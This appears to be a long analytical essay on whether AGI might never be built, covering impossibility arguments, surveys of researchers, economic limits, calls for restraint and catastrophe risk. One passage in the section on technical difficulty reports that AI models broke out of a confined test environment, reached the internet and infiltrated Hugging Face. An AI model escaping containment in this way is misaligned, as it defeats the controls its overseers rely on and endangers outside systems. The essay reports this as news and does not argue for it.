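Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the proof switches to a different problem in Step 2. Ingenia's problem is about samples of human behaviour, but Step 2 gives M samples from any source that a computer can imitate quickly, whether or not the source has anything to do with people. A method might learn human behaviour well and fail on most of these other sources. The theorem therefore shows that no tractable method can learn every source that a computer can imitate quickly, which computer scientists have more or less known since the 1980s.

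To show that the proof must be wrong, Guerzhoy replaces "AGI" in it with recognizing images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that no tractable method can learn to classify these photographs, yet a neural network learned to do so in 2012. A similar substitution would "prove" that no method can learn to tell dark images from bright ones.

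The underlying mistake is to infer that a particular problem is hard because it belongs to a hard family. Guerzhoy compares this to SAT, the problem of finding values of true and false that satisfy a list of logical conditions. SAT is usually assumed to be intractable in general, but it is easy when each condition involves only two variables. Human behaviour also has a lot of structure that a learner can exploit. For instance, a record of people's chess moves follows the rules of chess.

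This also undermines the claim that Ingenia's problem is easier than the real one. Perfect data make Ingenia's problem easier, but having to cope with arbitrary sources may make it much harder, so the theorem does not set a lower limit on the difficulty of building AGI.

Guerzhoy notes that the proof allows sources that nobody has shown to occur in human behaviour, such as a cryptographic function whose output is designed to be hard to predict. Van Rooij and colleagues could point out that the proof does restrict the sources, because a computer must be able to generate the samples in a reasonable time. That restriction is sensible if thinking is a tractable computation, but it doesn't exclude sources like the cryptographic function.

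Another defence would be that some human behaviour is unlearnable because people can carry out any algorithm, including cryptographic ones. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads. They can do more with pen and paper, but then the data could include the written steps, which might make learning easy. If the data leave out something essential, such as a cipher's secret key, learning becomes impossible for a reason that has little to do with intelligence. A successful proof would have to define human behaviour mathematically and show that the unlearnable part matters. It would probably also have to deal with inductive bias, a learning method's tendency to favour some patterns over others, since a method whose bias suits human behaviour might succeed where a blind search would fail.

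Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved AGI unlearnable. His reply has since appeared in the journal that published the original paper, and van Rooij and colleagues do not seem to have answered it in print. The reply looks decisive against their main claim, because their theorem, which may be correct, is about learning in general.

Van Rooij and colleagues also apply the theorem to existing systems, writing that today's AI fails even the low standard set for Ingenia, which is to act as a person might slightly more often than chance would allow. This is hard to believe, because a chatbot's answer to a question is very often something a person might write, while a random string of characters almost never is. This objection does not refute the theorem, because intractability concerns how the effort grows as situations get more complex, and a method can succeed at every level of complexity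 anyone has tried but fail at higher ones. Van Rooij and colleagues believe that ordinary human situations are already complex enough for the effort to become astronomical, but the theorem does not give the level of complexity at which this happens.

### Between "impossible" and "too hard"

Van Rooij and colleagues describe Ingenia's task as "possible in principle but provably infeasible". They assume that the brain runs a suitable program, so one exists, but they deny that anyone could find it. On their argument, the first link in the chain of conditions for AGI holds and the second, know-how, fails. A cleverer generation could not solve the problem either, because cleverness does not make an intractable problem tractable.

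Such a proof would make AGI impossible in principle only if it showed that every route to AGI needs more computation than the universe could supply. Ingenia's theorem covers less than that. Ingenia, the engineer, sees only what people do, while someone who scanned a brain to emulate it would have more information. Intractability also does not rule out succeeding by luck, although it can make that extremely improbable.

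Someone who finds the theorem convincing can answer in a survey that AGI is possible in principle but will never exist. An analyst who saw only those two answers might easily think she expects a ban or a shortage of money, when her reason is mathematical and would not change with policy or funding.

A second paper by Guerzhoy, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), gives a finer classification of arguments that language models cannot produce language at a human level. Some critics hold that no computer could do it, and others that a computer could but would take too long. Some think that a model could do it but could not learn how from a feasible amount of data, and still others that a model's structure is too simple to represent what it would need. A last group holds that human language is not a computational process. Guerzhoy finds that a surprising number of the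 arguments, including the Ingenia theorem, are ultimately about learning from data. If such an argument is right, it rules out one way of building AGI but leaves others open.

Guerzhoy also separates critics who say that a limit exists from those who say that one may exist. The first claim needs a proof, which he thinks nobody has. The second is a conjecture, and even without proof it can reasonably add a few percentage points to a person's probability that AGI will never be built.

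He adds a computational version of the argument from evolution that Chalmers used. If producing creatures that use language is intractable, then either the mathematicians' assumption about hard problems is false or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He finds it easier to doubt the assumption. These do not seem to be the only options, because a task can be intractable in general and still feasible at a particular size. Evolution had to produce human brains only once, at one level of complexity, and it had a planet and billions of years to do it. Its success still counts against the view that no physical process could feasibly find a human-level mind, but it is weaker evidence that engineers can do so in far less time.

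### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith (2022) argue that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. Jobst Landgrebe founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. In Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, a reviewer explains that he looked for the best book-length technical argument against imminent, world-ending AI and chose theirs. The second edition (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) keeps the same core argument.

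The argument's first premise is that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system. Its second is that nobody can model such systems mathematically in a form that a computer can run. In a complex system, many parts affect one another in ways that keep changing, so the system's past behaviour is a poor guide to its future behaviour. A model that fits everything a brain did last year may be wrong about what the brain does next.

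The second premise seems too strong if it means that a computer cannot usefully simulate a complex system. Nobody can predict where the ball in a real pinball machine will be after twenty bounces, because tiny differences in its path grow with every bounce. Programmers have still written very good pinball games, because the simulated ball only has to move as a real ball might. An emulated brain would likewise only have to behave as some intelligent person might, without predicting what a particular person will do. Landgrebe and Smith could correctly reply that brains are much harder to simulate than pinball. That is a reason to expect emulation to be difficult, but it does not prove that it cannot be done.

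The conclusion needs a third premise, that a machine can equal human intelligence only by running a model of the system that produces it in people. Engineers routinely build capabilities without such a model. Pocket calculators add without modelling a brain, and developers built today's language models without working out equations for the human nervous system. If AGI means a system that does the work people do, it need not contain a model of a brain, and the first two premises together do not rule it out.

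A defender could say that the work itself involves complex systems. Lawyers and nurses deal with people whose behaviour keeps changing, so the defender would expect a machine trained on past conversations to fail in new ones. This argument is better, but it no longer depends on modelling the brain, and anyone can check its prediction. Language models handle new conversations fairly well, though not always reliably. People also manage with what they have learned about others in the past.

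Smith's own remarks suggest a milder position than the book's. In University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule* (2022), he says that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of calculus, and that he and Landgrebe "are not holding our breath". But mathematics has had revolutions before, and if another one would make AGI possible, the obstacle is a lack of know-how, however long it lasts. Someone who accepts this account should attribute most of their probability that AGI will never be built to that lack of know-how rather than to impossibility.

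### A limit on machines that people trust

Another recent argument uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem and repairs a weakness in the earlier versions by Lucas and Penrose. Those versions worked only if the mathematician knew that the machine never makes a mistake. The new version applies only to machines that people are entitled to trust, so this knowledge follows from how the machines are defined.

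Suppose a system answers "yes", "no" or "don't know" to whether a given program will ever stop, and is never wrong. A program P could query the system about whether P itself will stop, then run forever if the answer is "yes" and stop otherwise. Both "yes" and "no" would be wrong, so the system has to answer "don't know", and P then stops. Anyone who trusts the system can work out that P stops, but the system cannot answer "yes".

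The reasoning is sound and shows that an accurate and trusted machine cannot answer every question that a person can. Like the older versions, it has little bearing on whether AGI will exist, because few jobs depend on such questions and a person would face the same limit if P used her answer instead of the machine's. The limit does not apply to a machine that sometimes makes mistakes or one that nobody has good reason to trust.

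### "AGI" as a term without a precise meaning

In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender call "AGI" "a vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance. Everyone else discussed so far has treated the term as the name of something that is either possible or not. Hanna and Bender mention that Mark Zuckerberg admits to having no short definition, while under a leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, a system counts as AGI if it could generate $100 billion in profit. They think the definitions mostly serve the financial interests of the companies that offer them, and that belief in AGI helps those companies attract public money and avoid regulation.

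The $100 billion test is a precise definition of AGI, but a system that was only very good at selling advertisements might pass it without having general intelligence.

People who share this view could respond in several ways to a survey that asks when AGI will exist. Some would skip the question and be left out of the results. Some would answer "never", meaning that nothing will ever deserve the name, and researchers would count them with people who think machines cannot reach human ability. Others would accept the survey's definition for the sake of argument and give a date. Three people with identical opinions about technology could therefore affect the average in three different ways, and a probability of "never" from any of them would be hard to interpret, because a probability must refer to something specific.

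Hanna and Bender are right that "AGI" is a vague term, but some machines would clearly qualify. "Tall" has no precise boundary either, yet everyone agrees that a seven-foot man is tall. A machine that did every cognitive job better than the best human worker would count as AGI on nearly any performance definition. A survey question that describes such a machine therefore has a definite meaning, whatever critics think of the term. Vagueness is a much bigger problem for claims that AGI has just arrived, because those concern machines near the boundary.

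### What the results of 2026 can test

A machine that does a task refutes the claim that no machine ever will. Several such claims would have looked safer a year earlier. When Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath problems in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. The comparison is rough because the sets differ, but the result is strong evidence against the view that mathematics of this difficulty is beyond computers.

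ARC-AGI-3 is harder to interpret. People can solve all of its puzzle environments, but the best score by a leading model in March 2026 was about 0.5%. Six months later, the ARC Prize Foundation reported two scores for Astra on the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context. The standard score is fairer for comparing Astra with other models, but the higher score refutes the claim that no machine could do the puzzles, because a model together with its software is still a machine.

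These results bear on what van Rooij and colleagues infer from the Ingenia theorem, though not on the theorem itself, which is mathematical. They wrote that AI's performance could not scale up to human complexity, but on these tests it rose very fast. They can answer that a high score does not make a system human-like, and that careful tests will expose the difference. They may be right, but they also write that anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it critically enough. Taken literally, this means that any success shows the test was inadequate. To make the claim testable, they would have to specify in advance a test that a decoy should fail. Landgrebe and Smith are in a similar position because no single benchmark covers all of human intelligence, but each new skill that machines acquire makes it less plausible that the remaining skills require a model of the brain.

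Guerzhoy expects that if a human-level system ever appears, people will see it demonstrated before anyone proves that it is possible. The dispute of September 2026 suggests that they may not agree on what they have seen. When Musser asked researchers about Astra, Agüera y Arcas repeated his view that the first language models were already general, because predicting the next word requires knowledge of the world as well as grammar. Ben Goertzel, who had been using Astra, found that it worked faster than he did but did nothing he couldn't do himself, and he thought it still lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, said that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet, and that it would be smaller than we are and learn better from much less data.

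None of these opinions depends on a disputed score. Engineers can test Bach's requirement by measuring how much data a system needs, although a definition of AGI based only on performance would not include it. Goertzel's creative spark would have to be defined before a machine could be tested for it. In Agüera y Arcas's view, AGI already exists, so the probability that it will never be built is zero.

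Someone who follows Searle can accept all these results without changing her forecast of "never", because she does not deny that a program could answer perfectly.

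## Why AGI might never be built even if it is possible

Even if AGI is possible, it may never be built. Researchers may fail to work out how to build it, nobody may think it worth the money, people may decide against it, or a disaster may come first. Any of these could also just delay AGI. An obstacle prevents AGI permanently only if it lasts for as long as there is anyone who could build AGI.

### Technical difficulty

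In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, published a report on the future of the field. Smith (2025), in *Report on the future of AI research*, explains that it drew on a panel of 24 experienced researchers and a survey that 475 AI researchers answered. In the survey's best-known result, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Scaling up means using larger models, more data and more computing power.

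Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presented the survey result as a judgment on large language models. The survey question was only about scaling up current approaches, which include more than language models. Someone who expected a new idea to produce AGI within ten years could therefore have answered "very unlikely".

The 76% may also come from fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which of the report's themes to answer questions about. For example, AAAI (2025) reports that 31% of respondents answered the questions on embodied AI (the study of agents with physical bodies), and warns that this group was self-selected.

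Other parts of the report suggest that many of the doubters were thinking of a different route to AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* notes that over 60% thought a system approaching human-like reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic, that is, based heavily on explicit rules and representations. According to the chapter on embodied AI, there are "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to agents that perform at human level or beyond.

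A later survey asked separately whether AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough and whether it can be achieved. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers who had published on AI or contributed to papers about it. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4% thought a breakthrough was needed, but only 3.9%, or four people, thought AGI could not be achieved. The sample was small and does not represent the whole field, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that most researchers who think AGI needs a breakthrough expect someone to make it.

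The AAAI researchers were specific about what was missing in early 2025. They said that AI systems struggled with long-term planning, could not learn continuously, lacked a structured memory of past episodes, and were weak at causal reasoning and at dealing with the physical world. Some of this has dated quickly:

- **Planning.** In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a confined test environment, connected to the internet and infiltrated Hugging Face, a site where developers share code, as The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn* recounts. Systems that could not carry out a long series of steps would not have managed this.
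- **Causal reasoning.** In the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, a player has to discover the rules by trying things out, and the best scores rose steeply during 2026.
- **Memory.** GPT-6 Astra did much better on those puzzles with OpenAI's software for managing its context. Memory apparently still limits the model, but engineers can supply some of what it lacks from outside.
- **Continuous learning.** This seems to have moved least. A model can take notes on a job, but it does not usually become better at the job as an apprentice would. The researchers in Yeni Akit's *Uzmanlardan korkutan uyarı* treat models that keep learning and gaining abilities without human help as a threshold still ahead.

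The physical world is probably still the hardest of these for machines, though it matters less if AGI only has to do cognitive work. Some respondents in 2025 also pointed to flat benchmark scores and the absence of OpenAI's rumoured GPT-5, which came out that August.

Technical difficulty would prevent AGI forever only if every method people could ever find failed. If researchers had a 5% chance of solving the problem in any given decade, they would have a 60% chance of still being stuck after a century, but less than a 1% chance after a thousand years. The probability of never succeeding stays substantial only if the chance per decade falls towards zero, perhaps because researchers run out of ideas worth trying or because the remaining ideas need more computation than any civilisation could supply. An intractability proof of the kind that van Rooij and colleagues attempted would be a reason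 to expect such a fall, but failure so far is not, and the chance per decade may well be rising. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, reports that those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research itself.

Researchers can deny that AGI is inevitable without forecasting that it will never be built. In a survey covered by Tech Brew (2025), 51% of AI researchers agreed that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed. Someone who thinks AGI is 90% likely should also disagree, because they still see a 10% chance that it won't happen.

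### Lack of economic incentive

Even if engineers knew how to build AGI, they might find no customers for it, because narrower tools could meet the demand. Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* describes a future of "Comprehensive AI Services", in which companies build systems for specific tasks that customers want done, such as translating a contract or designing a circuit. They also automate AI development, so that some services create new ones. Eventually, the services can together do nearly any task, and nobody has needed to build a single agent with its own goals.

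This is a plausible account of how the industry might develop, but it leads to "never" only if AGI has to be one unified agent. A collection of services that accepts any cognitive task, and builds whatever tool it lacks, meets a definition of AGI based on performance. Drexler himself presents the services "as General Intelligence" in his subtitle. A respondent who agrees with him could therefore answer "never" or give quite an early date, depending on how she interprets "a system".

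A more modest version of the argument better supports "never". Narrow tools might cover the profitable tasks, and nobody might bother to automate the rest. The AAAI researchers saw much promise in specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and a drug company that has AlphaFold gains little from a system that can also do unrelated work. But as narrow tools spread, fewer tasks will remain, and automating those will probably get cheaper. Some buyers will also want a general system so that they don't have to commission a tool for each new task.

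The other economic argument is that AGI would cost more than the labour it replaces. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders made running costs competitive with human wages one of the steps in their 2023 forecast. High running costs can delay AGI's adoption. Suppose a machine costs $500 an hour to run and does the work of someone who earns $50. No ordinary employer would use it, but if the cost halved every three years, it would match the wage in about ten. The argument supports "never" only if the cost stops falling while it is still too high, and it is hard to see what would stop it there. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, which costs less than a cent an hour at household electricity prices, so no law of nature makes general intelligence expensive to run, and artificial versions would have to remain far less efficient than the brain for ever.

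The economic argument is much stronger against AGI defined by cost than against AGI defined by performance. Under a performance definition, a machine too expensive for any employer to use would still count as AGI, and somebody would only have to build it once. A government might pay for it for military reasons, or a rich enthusiast out of curiosity, as people have paid for Moon landings and particle accelerators that never earned back their cost.

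Investors have so far acted as if there is something to gain. Venture capitalists put $56 billion into generative AI in 2024, according to Live Science. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped organise the AAAI report, thought in 2025 that the companies had committed too much to admit a mistake, and that many experts saw a bubble. Thomas Dietterich, who also contributed to the report, said that big technological advances have taken 10 to 20 years to show big returns and that the first companies often fail. By September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public. Business Today's *Machine vs. man* reports that many investors sold AI shares when industry leaders called for a slowdown, which suggests they had expected to profit from rapid development.

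Even if Russell is right about a bubble, that need not make it much more likely that AGI will never be built. As AAAI notes, AI has been through several "winters" after researchers promised too much, and work resumed after each. A crash would leave behind the published methods, many of the trained engineers and a lot of cheap second-hand computing equipment.

### Restraint

People might instead recognize that AGI would be profitable and still decide not to build it. For AGI never to be built, everyone able to build it would have to refrain, and so would their successors. If ten countries and companies each had a 90% chance of refraining for a century, and decided independently, the chance that all ten would refrain is only about 35%. A treaty could improve these odds by making one party's restraint depend on another's, but it would have to survive every later change of government.

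Katja Grace, a founder of the research group AI Impacts, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people hold back from valuable technologies more often than technologists tend to assume. Her examples include human cloning and genetic changes to human embryos. She also notes that American regulators blocked human trials of vaccines against a dangerous streptococcus from the 1970s to the 2000s, and that biologists suspended some gene-splicing experiments in the 1970s.

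These cases are good evidence that people sometimes hold back a technology, but much weaker evidence that the restraint lasts. The biologists agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California, in 1975 and resumed most of the work. The regulators eventually allowed the vaccine trials. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls, and a court later sent him to prison. The taboo among scientists seems, if anything, stronger since then, but gene-edited people now exist, and a forecast that something will never be done is wrong once a single defector does it.

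Human cloning is a better precedent. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned human since. But thirty years is not very long, and a country that cloned people would gain no military or economic advantage for decades, if at all. Biological weapons are more like AGI because they could give a country an advantage sooner. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them and then secretly ran an enormous programme to develop them.

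#### The calls of 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a *Statement on Superintelligence* that called for a prohibition. Calls for restraint became much more common in 2026, and several came from inside the industry. The employees' statement appeared in July, shortly after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published that month. In September Amodei wrote an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI endorsed. That month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill, which Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* summarises.

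| Proposal | What it would restrain | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Broad scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, and strong public support |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nothing yet: it asks the US government to support work on the tools needed to pace automated AI development | No date |
| AI Futures Project, July 2026 | Development of superintelligence | 2040 |
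| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | The pace of the most advanced AI | A slower pace, with no permanent halt |
| Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026 | "Advanced" AI development | A new federal regulator has set safety rules |
| Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026 | Superintelligent programs | Permanently |

Only the bill contains a permanent ban, and it covers programs that can both surpass human cognition and resist being shut down. A machine that only matched people, or that let them switch it off, would seem to fall outside it. The prohibition that the 2025 statement calls for could in practice last forever if scientists never agreed that superintelligence was safe, but it would still allow AGI below that level. The AI Futures Project says that people cannot prevent superintelligence and can only delay it until the world is ready.

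A serious ban on superintelligence might have to stop AGI too. If a human-level machine could quickly design a better one, regulators would want to intervene before anyone built the human-level machine. This is probably the best argument for counting proposals for such a ban towards "never", but it depends on a disputed view of how fast machines could improve themselves.

The companies' own pauses have been short or conditional. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped some testing while it improved the security of its test environments. *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company also suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026) reports that it paused training of its latest models again in September and said it would resume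 once it was confident of additional safeguards. OpenAI also postponed the release of a more powerful model. These decisions set the company back, but in each case it stopped in order to continue more safely.

Earlier in 2026 the US government blocked the release of powerful models from Anthropic and OpenAI on national security grounds, then later reversed the orders. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert surveyed in May and June 2026 gave a 50% chance that, by 2030, the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Such a restriction would keep a model from the public, but the company would already have built it.

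#### What researchers and voters favour

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured "slowing or stopping" frontier development. This matches the Cybernews survey, in which 39.2% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems and 15.7% wanted to suspend it (54.9% together), while 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* gives the same shares and, like Playtech, specifies that the suspension would be temporary. "Stopping" therefore meant a pause, and far more respondents chose slowing. Nearly half (48.5%) also expected AI to have a good effect on humanity in the long run, so they had reason to want it eventually.

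Opinion may have shifted since the AAAI survey, in which 70% opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place, but the two results are hard to compare because the samples differ and "research" covers much more than the development of frontier models. American voters appear more willing than researchers to accept a ban. In a Data for Progress poll of more than 1,300 likely voters, 68% supported the Sanders–Casar bill, including 63% of Republicans. But the bill combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban, and this single poll doesn't measure how many voters would still support the ban if it meant giving up a cure for a disease or a lead over China.

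#### Competition against restraint

Competition is the main reason to expect restraint to fail. Each company can reason that if it stops, a rival will build AGI anyway, and it will lose the profit and any influence over how AGI turns out. The same reasoning applies to countries. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the US Treasury making this argument: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." China called the American talk of pacing a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. If each side sees the other's offer to slow down as a trick, neither will slow down first.

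Companies in one country also find it awkward to agree on a slowdown. Altman said that any joint slowdown must not look like collusion between the laboratories or an attempt to write regulation that suits them. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips, said that a slowdown will not happen. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thought that a slowdown could be even harder to negotiate than the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. Those treaties limited weapons that both sides already had, so they are a discouraging precedent for an agreement never to build AGI.

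Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, rejects part of this argument. He says that the companies present the matter as a coordination problem when any of them could stop on its own. He is right that nothing forces them to continue, but this matters more for who is to blame than for the forecast, because if one company stopped, the others would carry on. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, adds that senior people at the labs see themselves as the good side and believe that things would go worse if they stopped. Leaders who think this way will keep going even when they are frightened.

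The competitive argument assumes that the first country to build AGI would benefit from it. If both governments came to believe that the winner would lose control of its AGI, each could stop without worrying that the other would gain by continuing. A disaster might persuade them. Advanced chips also come from very few factories, so a determined group of governments could probably enforce a ban for now.

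Maintaining a ban on training would be harder than imposing one. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek matched the performance of expensive American models at a fraction of the cost. If methods keep improving like this, inspectors will have to watch ever smaller projects, and eventually ordinary offices. In *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls for a pause on training frontier models. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replies that a ban on training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state". Hodak means this as an objection, but such a state is also one of the few ways a ban could become permanent. A world government with that much power might prevent AGI from being built for as long as it lasted.

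The events of 2025 and 2026 are therefore good reason to expect more delays, but little reason to expect a permanent halt. A forecaster who attributes much of her probability that AGI will never be built to restraint has to believe in a lasting taboo or a lasting power to enforce one, neither of which exists yet.

### Preemptive catastrophe

A nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or some other disaster could stop AI research before anyone builds AGI. The disaster would rule out AGI forever only if it killed everyone or left the survivors permanently unable to rebuild a technical civilisation. That condition is hard to meet. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's population, and Europe was printing books a century later. Survivors of a modern collapse might need a thousand years to recover, but that would only delay AGI.

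Forecasts of catastrophe usually don't measure the chance that a catastrophe prevents AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about disasters that kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. Assuming rapid AI progress by 2030, the median expert gave a 15% chance of such a disaster from any cause by 2100, and a 10% chance of one caused by AI. But in that scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans in cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, so AGI would already exist and a later disaster could not prevent it.

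The slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, is more relevant. In that scenario, the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 and attributed roughly 30% of all catastrophic risk to AI. Dividing 2% by 30% suggests a total catastrophic risk of about 7%, though medians from different questions can't strictly be combined this way. Most such catastrophes would leave billions of people alive, and some would happen after AGI had arrived, so the chance that a catastrophe prevents AGI this century is presumably well below 7% on these figures.

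Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI itself will kill everyone within a decade above 10%, but he also says that the risk from present models is low. He is worried about more capable machines, and many of the disasters he has in mind would happen because somebody had built AGI, so they don't add to the probability that it will never be built. A weaker system could cause a catastrophe that prevents AGI from being built, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, and 37.9% of the Cybernews respondents named human misuse as the greatest danger of the next ten years.

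However small the risk is, it belongs in any unconditional forecast, meaning one that makes no assumption about how the world goes:

P(AGI ever) = P(no preemptive catastrophe) × P(AGI ever | no preemptive catastrophe)

A forecaster may think that AGI is possible, affordable and unstoppable, and be certain that it will come if civilisation survives. If she also sees a 3% chance of a catastrophe that permanently prevents AGI, she has to give "never" a probability of 3%.

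Her figure also depends on how soon she expects AGI, because a longer wait leaves more time for something to prevent it. If the risk of a civilisation-ending disaster were 0.1% a year, the total risk would be about 0.5% over five years and 26% over three hundred. A hard technical problem or a long ban can therefore make "never" more likely, even if the problem would eventually have been solved or the ban lifted.

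## Survey questions that exclude some reasons for "never"

A survey question can exclude some of these obstacles. For example, a forecaster who gives "never" a 3% probability only because of the risk of catastrophe should give it zero if she must assume no catastrophe. Many surveys of AI experts include such an assumption, or a definition with a similar effect, but they do not all exclude the same reasons. Some also have no "never" option.

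### Polls without conditions

In 2006 Dartmouth College hosted AI@50, a conference marking fifty years since its summer project on AI. Participants voted on multiple-choice questions. The organisers did not publish the results, but Müller and Bostrom obtained three of them from the organisers and printed them in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). One question was when machines would first be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of 123 voters, 50 (41%) chose "never", 50 chose more than 50 years, and 23 chose an earlier date.

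The voters did not have to assume anything, so they could answer "never" for any reason, from the nature of mind to a nuclear war. The words "every other aspect" probably explain much of the high share of "never" votes, since a machine that did every job but felt no grief might not qualify. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* cites Luke Muehlhauser, who suggests that some voters may have taken the question to be partly about consciousness, and that many voters were probably students. The word "simulate" makes "never" a less likely answer. Searle, for example, accepted that a computer could simulate a mind, so he could have given a date.

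The participants also voted on when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. Only 15 of 110 voters (14%) chose "never". If all 110 had also voted on the first question, at most 13 of the 50 people who chose "never" there missed this vote. At least 37 of them therefore voted on both questions, and at most 15 of those chose "never" again. So at least 22 people expected this understanding to come one day, but still thought that machines would never simulate every aspect of intelligence. Their reason was apparently not that working out how the brain is organised is impossible. They may have thought that intelligence includes something besides thought, or that nobody would build the machine, but we can't tell which from the votes.

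Polling at a conference can also leave out people who would answer "never", because people who think human-level AI will never exist have little reason to attend a conference about building it. According to the World Economic Forum (2018), two AI research companies, GoodAI and SingularityNET, polled people at a conference on human-level AI in Prague in 2018. Only 2% thought human-level AI would never exist, and 37% expected it within ten years.

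James Barrat and Ben Goertzel also offered "never" as an answer when they polled participants in AGI-11, a 2011 conference on AGI. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey*, 60 people chose a period in which "AGI (however I define it)" would be "effectively implemented". Letting respondents use their own definitions avoided an argument about them, but two people who chose "never" may have ruled out different things. "Implemented" could mean either built or put to use, so someone who expected governments to allow AGI in laboratories and ban it everywhere else could reasonably have given either a date or "never".

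### Dates with and without extra money

An earlier survey in the same conference series directly tested one reason, lack of funding. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports the views of 21 attendees of AGI-09 in 2009, most of them active AI researchers. The respondents estimated when AI would reach four milestones: passing the Turing test, doing as well as a third grader, producing science worthy of a Nobel Prize, and surpassing humans. They gave one set of estimates for existing levels of funding and another for a world that spent $100 billion a year on AGI research.

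The assumption of $100 billion in funding moved respondents' dates by only a few years, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, although a typing error meant that some of them read $1 billion. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) report in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* that many respondents thought AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated people, which does not take much money. Several expected large amounts of money to slow the work, because researchers would turn to fundraising and administration. The respondents stood to gain from more funding, so their doubts about it are probably sincere.

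Asking for a forecast twice, first without and then with the assumption of plentiful funding, is more informative than asking only with it. Someone who thinks AGI will never be built because nobody will fund the research should change her answer from "never" to a date when told to assume the funding. A researcher who sees only the second answer cannot tell that she doubted the research would be funded.

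The survey could not show much about "never", though, because every respondent gave at least a 10% chance to some milestone within a few decades. For the Turing test, the median dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance were 2020, 2040 and 2075. Extra research money also removes only part of the economic argument, because it pays for inventing AGI but does not create customers for a machine that costs more to run than the workers it would replace.

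### Assuming that nothing halts progress

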